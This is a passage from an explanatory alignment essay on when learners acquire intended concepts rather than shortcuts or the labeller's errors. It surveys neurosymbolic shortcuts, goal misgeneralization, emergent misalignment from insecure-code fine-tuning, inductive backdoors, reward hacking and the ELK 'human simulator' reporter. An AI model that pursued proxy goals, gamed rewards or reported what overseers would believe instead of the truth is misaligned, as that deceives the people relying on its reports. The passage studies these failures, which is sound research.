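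A theorem by Wang and colleagues distinguishes addition from two-bit parity. If a network uses the same reader throughout, and the formula gives different labels to any two lists that each repeat one concept, such as (3, 3) and (4, 4), then the error on the concepts goes to zero as the error on the labels does. Addition meets the condition on the formula because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 are different, but two-bit parity does not, because it gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same label. The proof also relies on repeated digits appearing in training. In the even-and-odd example, the formula meets the condition, but the wrong reading still fits every label because a pair with one even and one odd digit never contains a repeat.

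Another natural assumption is that the network never reads two different digits as the same one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines when this assumption leaves only one reading that fits the labels. In its opening example, the digits run from 0 to 3, and the labels establish only that 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one readings fit. The paper proves that the correct reading can be unique only if no swap of two digits turns one fitting reading into another. That condition isn't enough, as the even-and-odd example shows. Swapping only 0 and 1 would change the sum of 0 and 3, and every other single swap would also change some training sum, but swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9, all at once, preserves every training sum.

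Checking for shortcuts can be hard even when the formula and the training combinations are known exactly. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of constraints has only one solution is coNP-complete in their setting. A shortcut can be verified quickly once found, but no known method can quickly rule out shortcuts in every case. Counting them is harder still. For small problems, an ordinary constraint solver can list all the shortcuts, so designers can find many ties before training.

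Even when several solutions fit every label, they may agree about some of the concepts. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, assume that the network groups images of the same digit together and only has to work out which digit each group represents. They prove that it can learn the task if exactly one assignment of digits to groups satisfies all the constraints, and that otherwise no amount of data guarantees success. If d of the L groups receive different digits in different solutions, the expected error with unlimited data is at most d/L. In Takemura and colleagues' example, all four digits differ between solutions, so the bound is 100 percent. Adding 0 + 0 = 0 would determine 0, and therefore 3, leaving only 1 and 2 interchangeable. The bound would then be 50 percent, and a network that swapped 1 and 2 would reach it if all four digits were equally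 common.

These counts cover only deterministic readings, but a network could also blend several. For methods based on probabilistic logic, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues showed that any blend of fitting readings also fits, so two fitting readings can produce infinitely many, although some networks cannot represent every blend. Ruling out blends requires an assumption called extremality, which says that if two lists of concepts lead to different labels, a system that spreads probability across both is always less confident of any label than it could be with one list alone. Under this assumption and the earlier ones about inputs and formulas, a task with no deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts at all, and any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts.

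### Learning the formula too

In many systems, the network is not given the formula and has to learn it together with the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Each candidate now pairs a way of reading the concepts with a formula for using them. Some differences between pairs are harmless. For example, a network may use its internal symbol for 7 to represent a 3, as long as its formula also treats that symbol as a 3. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore require only that the concepts and the formula be correct up to a consistent renaming, and they call every other pair that fits the labels a joint reasoning shortcut.

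Many more candidates fit the labels when the formula is learned too. For a task where the label records whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts with the formula fixed and about 100,000 with it learned. The positive theorem still holds, so if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts and the other assumptions are met, a perfect fit to the labels guarantees the right concepts and the right formula, up to renaming.

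The experiments followed the theory closely. Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts, and a standard network trained on this task without concept labels had F1 scores of 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. When it had to learn whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 on the labels but 0.09 on the digits. Another system, given the correct formula from the start, scored 0.99 on the labels but only 0.43 on the digits.

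In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues left out of the training data every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The remaining pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A simple shortcut fits all of these pairs. The network records each digit as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracts the second number from the first. This gives 0 for two digits of the same parity and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is wrong.

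| Extra training | Label score on familiar kinds of pair | Label score on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct formula demonstrated | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Every digit labelled | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with every digit labelled, the formula could still go wrong on a combination that training never included. Demonstrating the formula on the true digits did not help by itself, because the network could misclassify the digits before applying it.

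A common benchmark, MNIST-EvenOdd, reverses the even-and-odd example by training only on pairs of the same parity. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues used 16 such pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. One of their systems scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, even though it used the same reader for both images. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) tests networks on pairs of mixed parity after this kind of training. An existing method with no labelled digits recognised 27 percent of these pairs, while the paper's own method, with one labelled image of each digit, recognised 96 percent.

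### Equally good models and equally rewarded goals

Similar ties arise in ordinary neural networks, which have no written formula. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The copies were all about 76 percent accurate on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy was about 20 percent, and the standard deviation was more than 2 percentage points. The ordinary test could not have shown which copies would be more accurate on pixelated photographs.

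When two goals earn the same reward in training, an agent that learns by trial and error may learn the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent could earn it either by seeking the coin or by running to the end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. They describe such an agent as one that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

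The result shows that two goals can fit the training equally well and that an agent can learn the unintended one. It doesn't show that agents usually do, since that depends on their inductive bias, the tendency to choose one rule over another when both fit. CoinRun may well have favoured the wrong goal, because running right is useful at almost every moment, while the coin matters only at the end.

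*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates failures of skill from failures of goal more carefully. Its experiments use three small games, each with an intended goal and a proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, for example, the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. When keys are scarce and chests plentiful, an agent whose goal is to collect keys does about as well as one whose goal is to open chests. The researchers call such levels "non-distinguishing" and levels where the two goals require different behaviour "distinguishing".

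With nearly every mixture of training levels, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, some did badly at the intended goal. The researchers then scored the same behaviour by the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward. Agents scored well on the proxy goal where they scored badly on the intended one, whereas an agent that was simply incompetent would have scored badly on both.

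### Fine-tuning language models on examples with two readings

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A language model already represents many concepts before fine-tuning, so a narrow set of examples can fit both a narrow rule and a much broader one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Every example fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "act against the person you are talking to".

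The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set, about 20 percent of its answers were plainly malicious or hostile to humanity, while the original model gave no such answers. Most of the trained model's answers remained normal, so it had not simply replaced one rule with another. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the requests for insecure code a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Writing the code was then a way of helping, so the malicious rule no longer fitted the examples, and the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The control is persuasive because the model learned to write exactly the same code in both experiments.

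Harmless training data can also fit more than one concept. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to use outdated 19th-century names for bird species. The examples fit both the rule "use old names for birds" and the broader rule "answer as if this were the 19th century". When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes followed the broader rule, and it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. No training example had asked about inventions, so no label ruled out that answer.

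## Finite data and regularisation

With unlimited labels, a learner comes to predict the labeller's judgements, including every mistake that is predictable from the learner's input. Real training sets are finite, and a learner usually picks up some patterns before others. If it learns the intended concept before it learns when the labeller errs, limited data or training can leave it with the concept.

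### Wentworth's window

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes one way that noisy labels could lead a learner to use the intended concept instead of modelling the labeller's judgement. He starts with a model that has learned from unlabelled data to represent human values in some simple way. Someone then trains a second learner, with access to the first, on labels that record what people want. Wentworth thinks such labels are always a proxy at best, but he supposes that these are also very noisy. The second learner can score well by using the existing representation of human values. It could score better by modelling how people produced the labels, but the labels are too noisy for it to detect this.

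The labels therefore have to fall within a window, good enough to point the learner to the concept but too noisy for it to work out how people made them. Wentworth warns, "This window may not even exist." He expects most training objectives to miss it, because they are so far from what people want that even a little data distinguishes the two. Developers might still reach it by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that behave well, though that could also select systems that only appear to. If the first model does represent human values simply, he gives this route a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Without that assumption, his estimate for the short term is about 10 percent.

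These numbers are guesses, and the essay doesn't calculate how wide the window might be. A rough calculation shows what its width depends on.

### How many examples reveal the labeller's mistakes

Suppose that a learner chooses the rule with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the rule plus the bits needed to specify the labels given the rule. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse learners of this kind. For n yes-or-no labels, a rule f that disagrees with a fraction d of them has a total description length of about

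length(f) + n·H(d), where H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d).

H is the binary entropy. The second term is the number of bits needed to list the rule's exceptions, and it grows with the number of examples, while the first term stays the same.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the labeller's rule takes 2,000 more bits to specify than the intended concept, because it must also specify when the labeller errs. If the labeller makes systematic errors on a share e of examples, the labeller's rule fits every label, while the concept needs H(e) extra bits per example to record the errors, where H is the binary entropy. The two descriptions are equally long after 2,000/H(e) examples. If e is 2 percent, H(e) is about 0.14 bits, and the labeller's rule becomes the shorter description after about 14,000 examples. If e is 0.1 percent, this takes about 175,000 examples.

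Now suppose that random errors also flip 20 percent of the labels. With e at 2 percent, the labeller's rule disagrees with 20 percent of the recorded labels, and the concept disagrees with 21.2 percent. The evidence per example falls to H(0.212) − H(0.2), or about 0.023 bits, so the crossover moves to about 86,000 examples.

| Labels flipped at random | Crossover with 2% systematic errors | Crossover with 0.1% systematic errors |
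|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 examples | 175,000 examples |
| 20% | 86,000 examples | 1.7 million examples |
| 40% | 870,000 examples | 17 million examples |

Noise also makes the concept harder to learn. Suppose a cruder rule, such as "yes if nobody entered the room", is 500 bits shorter than the concept and disagrees with 10 percent of the labels before any random flips. With 2 percent systematic errors and no flips, the concept has the shortest description between about 1,500 and 14,000 examples. With 20 percent flips, that range becomes about 6,100 to 86,000. Someone with 3,000 examples would do better without the flips, and someone with 50,000 would do better with them.

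There can also be no window. If the labeller makes systematic errors on 10 percent of examples and the cruder rule disagrees with 12 percent of the labels, the concept needs about 8,300 examples to overtake the cruder rule. By then the labeller's rule already has the shortest description, having overtaken the concept at about 4,300. There is also no window if the labeller's rule is itself shorter than the concept, because it also fits the labels better. The calculation does not settle whether the concept is shorter, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

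A real learner also has far more than three rules to choose from, and some will fit a sample by luck. Grünwald and Langford showed that when errors are not random, choosing the shortest description can lead to a poor rule even with unlimited data. Zhu and Srebro build on this result, and their formula gives a worst-case error of about 9 percent when the best available rule gets 2 percent of the labels wrong. They prove that a learner can avoid this by giving the rule's length more weight as the data grow, for example in proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

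This repair delays the switch to the labeller's rule but doesn't rule it out. Multiplying the length term by ten multiplies every crossover in the table by ten, and weighting it by √n moves the first crossover from 14,000 examples to 200 million. Zhu and Srebro measure error against the recorded labels, so their guarantee is still that the learner eventually matches the labeller. A weight that grows at least as fast as the number of examples can prevent the switch permanently, but in the worst case the learner then does no better than guessing.

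### Networks that switch rules

Trained networks do make switches of this kind. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images came from several groups and contained three clues. The intended clue was the digit's shape. The digit's colour also tended to go with the answer, but differently in each group. The third clue was a small watermark in the last column of pixels, taken from a set used only for that group. A network that memorised the watermarks could therefore identify an image's group and predict its label more accurately.

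Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of a rule based on each clue by adding up the extra loss a network incurs while learning the rule. They then predicted how many examples would make networks switch from one clue to another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data moved networks from colour to shape in one set-up and from shape to watermarks in another, where reliance on shape was highest at an intermediate amount of data. Networks needed more examples to switch to watermarks when there were more watermarks to memorise.

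The watermark resembles a labeller's habits because it helps predict the recorded label but has nothing to do with the digit. The results are good evidence that a window can exist in a real network, but weaker evidence about messier tasks, because Marty and colleagues designed the clues to be separable. Even then, the networks shifted gradually, and some used two clues at once near the switching point. Marty and colleagues also expect pretraining to make complex rules learnable from fewer examples. That would help a learner reach Wentworth's window sooner, but pretraining on human writing could also teach it how labellers think, in which case it would leave the window sooner too.

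More training can have the same effect as more data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that a small network moved during training from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict the colours of balls drawn from urns. A model could learn a general rule for any urn, or memorise the training urns and work out which one it was seeing. With an intermediate number of training urns, models first followed the general rule, then switched to the memorised urns after more training. The switch gave better predictions on the training data but not on new urns.

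The simpler rule is not always the one people want. With too little data, for example, some of Marty and colleagues' networks relied on colour instead of shape. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, analyse cases like this, in which a simple solution u is misaligned and a complex solution v is the intended one. They use a theorem about Bayesian learners, which weigh solutions by probability. Let ℓ be a solution's loss per example and λ a measure of its complexity. For large n, the theorem implies that the learner prefers the simple solution roughly as long as

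n / log n < [λ(v) − λ(u)] / [ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)].

Here a shortage of data favours the unintended rule, even if every label is correct. The theorem describes ideal Bayesian learners, and gradient descent may behave differently. But the formula shows that limiting the data helps only when the intended concept is the simpler rule.

### The vault's margin of error

In an appendix to the report on the guarded vault, Christiano and colleagues take a stricter view of errors in the data. They say that learning the direct translator requires, in some sense, no systematic errors at all, because any such error favours the human simulator. They still don't regard errors as the main obstacle, since perfect labels would not rule out the simulator. They argue that a method that reliably produced the translator from perfect labels would also tolerate some small number of mistakes. Until the size of this margin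 of error is known, they say, it is very hard to predict whether the need for perfect data will block the approach.

The description-length calculation gives a rough idea of how such a margin would behave. Suppose the translator is 2,000 bits shorter than the simulator. With 10,000 examples, it remains the shorter description of the labels as long as no more than about 310 of them are systematic errors. With a billion examples, the limit is about 80. The tolerable error rate falls from 3 percent to less than one in ten million, so collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse.

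Christiano and colleagues are more cautious. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, they are confident they can tolerate error rates well below one in 10,000, at which the examples would usually contain no mistakes. For a billion examples, they discuss an error rate of one in a billion and suggest several ways to reach it.

The first is a more forgiving loss. If training rewards exact imitation, the simulator scores better by reproducing every arbitrary quirk in how people answer. Christiano and colleagues would instead generate a second answer to the same question and penalise the first only if a person finds it unambiguously worse. An honest answer should almost never lose this comparison, but many bad answers would not lose either. For example, if the diamond stayed in the room, a reporter that gave this outcome a 10 percent chance was not unambiguously wrong. They suggest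 addressing this problem by estimating probabilities from many sampled outcomes.

A forgiving loss does not help when a person is confidently wrong, as with a screen in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues propose training another AI to raise caveats, which are ways the person's judgement could be mistaken. The person can then decline to judge, which does no harm if enough clear cases remain. They think raising caveats is fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and human judgements. They concede that a sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, so they assume that some other method keeps this AI honest.

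More efficient learning would also help, since a smaller dataset contains fewer mistakes. But a method that speeds up learning may also favour the simulator. For instance, a reporter that learns faster by sharing parameters with the predictor may also get the predictor's model of human beings.

The last suggestion is to check only the labels that matter most. Suppose the developers have some held-out cases on which the translator and the simulator disagree. They can use the gradients of the loss to estimate which training examples most influence the reporter's answers on those cases, and then carefully relabel those examples or throw them out. In the vault, throwing them out is safer, because a person who watches a perfect screen again will probably make the same mistake.

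### Stopping early and penalising large weights

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a learner from fitting its data too closely. Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. A weight penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, so a parameter grows only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty. Christiano and colleagues use such a penalty as a stand-in for a penalty on complexity, though they say it is probably not the most realistic choice.

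A model with two parameters can illustrate both methods. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, let c(x) be the correct answer, and let s(x) be 1 on the 2 percent of clips with a screen and 0 on all others. The model's output is

f(x) = a·c(x) + b·s(x).

The diamond is missing from every screen clip, so the correct answer is −1, but the labeller always records +1. The model's output on these clips is b − a, so its answer is correct as long as b is smaller than a. With a = 1 and b = 2, the model fits the labels perfectly and so repeats the labeller's mistake on every screen clip.

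Suppose training starts with both parameters at zero and reduces the average squared error by gradient descent. All the clips affect a, but only the screen clips affect b, so b grows much more slowly. In units where a reaches 0.9 at about time 3, b overtakes a at about time 35. Stopping between these times gives a model that fits the ordinary clips well and is right about the screens. A weight penalty can keep the model right about the screens however long training lasts. Adding μ(a² + b²) to the average squared error keeps b below a if μ is greater than about 0.021. At that value, a settles at about 0.96 instead of 1.

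Random errors take much longer to fit than systematic ones. In a set of 10,000 clips, 200 screen clips all push b in the same direction. If the model needs a separate parameter to memorise a random error, only one clip pushes on that parameter, so fitting it takes about 200 times as long. Early stopping therefore protects much more against random errors than against systematic ones.

The protection also depends on how prominently the model represents the screen. If s(x) were 10 on screen clips instead of 1, b would need to be only a tenth as large. Training would fit it much faster, so the model would copy the labeller's mistakes from the start. A pretrained model that already strongly represents "this would fool a person" might do the same.

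### Learning first, memorising later

Experiments on large networks show the same order for random errors. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit even completely shuffled labels, so they have the capacity to memorise mistakes. But *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found that when only some labels are wrong, networks first learn to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled examples, and later memorise the wrong labels. The paper proves that both phases also occur in simple linear models. It also proposes a penalty that draws a network towards its own earlier predictions, which prevented the memorisation.

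A 2020 proof, summarised in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), supports early stopping more directly. It shows that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise, and that a network has to move its weights far from their initial values to fit the remaining wrong labels. The second result is also a reason to penalise distance from the initial weights.

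Knowing when to stop is harder. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) tracks two quantities: the share of memorised examples whose labels are correct, and the share of correctly labelled examples that the network has memorised. The first falls during training as the second rises, and the paper recommends stopping where they cross. Finding that point exactly requires the true labels. People who know only the labels' error rate can stop when the training error falls to that rate, because a network that had learned exactly the concept would have that training error. This is a weak safeguard for the vault, because the owner cannot estimate from the labels how often undetectable tampering occurs, and a network with the right training error could still be wrong about clips that were labelled correctly.

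Memorising random errors does little damage to what a network has learned. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* reports that when networks had memorised wrong labels, probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) could generalise better than the networks' own answers did. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems by reusing the mechanisms they had learned for solving them correctly. In a model trained on four-digit addition, memorisation only slightly shifted the activity of existing neurons.

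Random errors also give networks no common rule to learn. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images. If a labeller always misread screens, however, networks that learned this habit would give the same wrong answers on new screen clips. The memorisation experiments are therefore reassuring about careless labellers, but they give little evidence about labellers who cannot see what matters.

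### Staying close to a starting model

Developers of language models often use a third kind of regularisation. They begin with a model π₀ that has already learned to write, fit a reward model r to people's comparisons of its answers, and train the language model to earn a high reward. From the reward they subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and π₀. The best model under this penalty gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

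π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

An answer that π₀ would give once in a million times needs a reward about 14β higher than a common answer's to become equally likely. The penalty is therefore good at suppressing strange answers that the reward model overrates, but much less effective against ordinary ones, such as flattering answers.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise text under penalties of different strengths and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which people disliked but the reward model apparently scored highly.

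This shows that limiting the departure from the starting model can improve results. But the experiment used people's preferences as the standard of success, so it measured the gap between the reward model and the labellers and could not detect a gap between what the labellers preferred and what made a summary good.

Later work found the same curve in other settings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and found that its score rose with the square root of the divergence before levelling off or falling. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found an inverted U in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a partial explanation. It proves that, under general conditions, as a developer optimises a proxy harder, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses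 direction exactly once. A developer who could measure the true reward would therefore need to look for only one peak.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their model, a developer has M comparisons and lets the trained model diverge from the starting model by at most K. The greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving further from the starting model.

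They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model as the annotator and training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best improvement they could achieve followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The formula implies small returns to data, since 500 times as many comparisons roughly double the safe divergence and raise the achievable improvement by about 40 percent.

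Aouad and colleagues assume that annotators make only random errors, so in their analysis more comparisons always justify a larger departure from the starting model. That advice can fail when errors are systematic, because more comparisons then make the reward model match the annotators' judgements more closely, including their mistakes. A developer who relaxes the penalty as the data grow gives the language model more room to exploit those mistakes.

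## Inductive bias: whether the concept or the labeller is easier to learn

The calculations about limited data assumed that the intended concept takes 2,000 fewer bits to specify than the labeller's rule. Nobody has measured this difference for a real system, and the labeller's rule could be shorter.

Whether the concept or the labeller is easier to learn matters most when the labels contain no mistakes, because both then fit the labels equally well. Friedl and colleagues proved their impossibility result for training strategies that don't favour any agent over an equally capable one. Real training procedures do favour some agents, so they could still produce one that learns the intended concept. But this bias no longer helps if the labeller makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, because Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent then simulates the labeller.

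### The intended policy and the instrumental policy

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training one AI both to make money for him and to answer questions, such as why Alice wired $1,000 to his bank account. The training set contains only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it inferred from secret talks that a merger was coming, he wants it to tell him about both the merger and the talks.

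He distinguishes the intended policy, which is to answer honestly, from the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answers get a low loss. The instrumental policy produces good answers only while the loss rewards them. A human simulator follows this policy when the loss measures agreement with human answers. Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem, since a model can learn to give whatever answers get a low loss under the new one.

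Christiano thinks it is natural for an AI to learn either to translate its model of the world into ordinary language or to predict what people would answer. There may be a simple way to translate. But an AI that makes money already has to predict people and can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, whereas it may have to build the translation from scratch.

### Why the concept might be easier

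A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how their concepts relate and how they draw conclusions, while a direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor's calculations. Christiano and colleagues point out that this difference should grow if a reporter has to answer only one kind of question. A translator needs only a handful of concepts to report where the diamond is, but a simulator still needs nearly all of the person's model, because the person's answer could depend on anything they noticed in the footage.

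Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that predictors with limited computing power will work with summaries such as "tree", which is a reason to expect that the concepts will be easy to locate. The exact positions of a tree's molecules affect distant things, but random motion in the air between swamps the effect, so the summary leaves out almost nothing that matters far away. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about a thing that is relevant far away and doesn't depend much on what counts as far.

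He thinks "human" is clearly a natural abstraction. He suggests that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so values should be one component of the summary. This last step is the least certain and accounts for the largest share of the doubt behind his 70 percent estimate. He later explained that he had meant the things people care about, and he raised his estimate for those to at least 85 percent but remained less sure about values themselves. The argument is stronger for the vault, because a diamond is an ordinary physical object and its theft has consequences that a good predictor must track.

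### What people say is also a concept

A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that a very good predictor would also have a concept of what people say about values, and probably several such concepts for different groups. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will match the labels better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the plan to fail even if natural abstractions exist. He added that his estimate of 10 to 20 percent for the supervised step already reflected this problem.

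*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the same objection about trees. A person decides whether something is a tree by some procedure, which gives the wrong answer for a good enough fake. A model that predicts people needs to represent that procedure, including its mistakes. "Actually a tree" might mean whatever the person would conclude after unlimited study of biology. But that study might never reach a settled answer, and any answer it did reach would predict what the person says today less well than their current procedure does.

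This is a good argument that a model trained on human writing will represent people's judgements, but it doesn't show that the model will lack the true concept, which may help it predict everything other than people. Much of the post's remaining optimism rests on this possibility, though the post also predicts that a model's own concepts will drift further from human ones as the model becomes more capable. If the model has both concepts, the question is which one a reporter can access more easily.

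### Short programs and small circuits

Whether the concept or the labeller is easier to learn depends partly on how we measure simplicity. A short program could take a million years to run, but a small circuit does little computing, because a circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations and its size is the number of them. In several posts in 2021, Christiano considered what a search for short programs would find and what a search for small circuits would find.

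A search for short programs can favour the simulator, because a program can reuse the predictor's existing model of people in a few lines. Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. The predictor's model of the world takes a trillion bits. A translator takes another 10,000, because it has to specify how words relate to that model. A simulator takes only another 1,000, enough to point to the part of the model that describes what people write in the training set.

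Christiano proposed offsetting the bits needed for the translator by using it to reduce the bits needed for the world model. Training would first fix the translator, the simulator and half of the world model, which would take half a trillion plus 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half, including the model of people, while requiring the translator and simulator to agree on a set of reliable answers. Most possible models of people would use words wrongly and fail this test. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ passed, the requirement would reduce the bits needed by 10,000, and the total would be a trillion plus 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone. This produces a tie at best, and he proposed better labels to break it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with him, found numerous problems with the proposal and ways to patch some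 of them.

A search for small circuits seems to favour the translator. A circuit that simulated a person would have to include every operation in the simulation, and a circuit that stored the facts about what words mean would be smaller. But the predictor may already simulate a person as part of making its predictions. The smallest reporter might then copy the simulated person's answer, which would add almost nothing to its size. Christiano called the idea of searching for small circuits a bit silly and doubted that it would work in the worst case, though he kept returning to it.

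The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* credits Collin Burns with an argument that honest reporting has a short description. Correct answers to 200 yes-or-no questions that no human can answer take up 200 bits, and they might be enough to separate a reporter that tells the truth from one that repeats human opinion. A program that stores this list and searches for a reporter that matches it would then be short, but it would be impractical because nobody has the list and the search could take an immense amount of computing. A neural network would have to contain the reporter itself, which could be very large.

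### When translation becomes the longer rule

Christiano also saw a difficulty that doesn't depend on reusing a model of people. The predictor and the person may divide up the world differently. The predictor might track individual bacteria, while the person knows only that Alice is ill. A translator then needs a map from every relevant state of the predictor's world to a state of the person's. A simulator doesn't need this map, because it uses the predictor to work out what the camera will show and then works out what a person would infer from the pictures. Christiano suspected that simulation is often simpler, but he described his argument as shaky and wanted worked examples. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of work with him, was an early attempt at one.

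The 2021 report on the vault contains a fuller version of this argument. Christiano and colleagues use it against a complexity penalty, the first of five penalties they consider. They assume error-free labels, so the translator and the simulator have the same loss, and training favours whichever has the smaller penalty. They reject a penalty if they can describe any coherent case in which it would favour the simulator, however unlikely.

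A complexity penalty should favour the translator over the simulator, because the simulator has to specify a whole human mind. But the size of a human mind is fixed, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Finding the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, but the definition of "a person" gets longer if it uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or quantum fields.

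The Game of Life gives a precise example of this. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Suppose that this grid is the whole physical world. The predictor uses these rules to track every history of the cells that is consistent with its observations. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain changes in these counts in terms of objects. One kind of object, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally, and another, A, has size 4 and stays still.

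Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place. The translator looks up the pattern of cells for a D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have this pattern there. It must therefore store the full pattern for every kind of object. The simulator extracts the counts from the predictor's histories and applies the people's own theory of objects to those counts, so it has to store only that theory.

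With patterns of four or five cells, the translator is clearly shorter. Now suppose there are five kinds of larger object, each filling a square w cells wide, and the people's theory takes 5,000 bits (these numbers are invented). If the patterns have no regularities, listing them takes 5w² bits.

| Width of each object | Bits for the translator's patterns | Bits for the people's theory |
|---|---|---|
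| 10 cells | 500 | About 5,000 |
| 100 cells | 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| 1,000 cells | 5 million | About 5,000 |

The theory hardly gets longer, because "size 5,000" takes only a few more bits to write than "size 5". Beyond a width of about 32 cells, a complexity penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues argue that computing time also comes to favour the simulator, since the translator has to check every cell of a pattern while the people's observations stay coarse.

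The example shows that translation can be the longer rule, but it is weaker evidence about what realistic predictors will do. A predictor that follows every cell is the kind of low-level simulation that Wentworth distinguishes from realistic systems. One with limited computing power would probably represent a D as a single object to save computation, and a translator could then point to that representation without storing the pattern. Christiano has also said that he expects the translator to be arbitrarily complex only in absolute terms, not relative to the predictor. But if a predictor takes a trillion bits and its translator takes a thousandth as many, the translator still takes a billion, which could easily be more than a model of how people answer questions about diamonds would take.

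### Four more penalties

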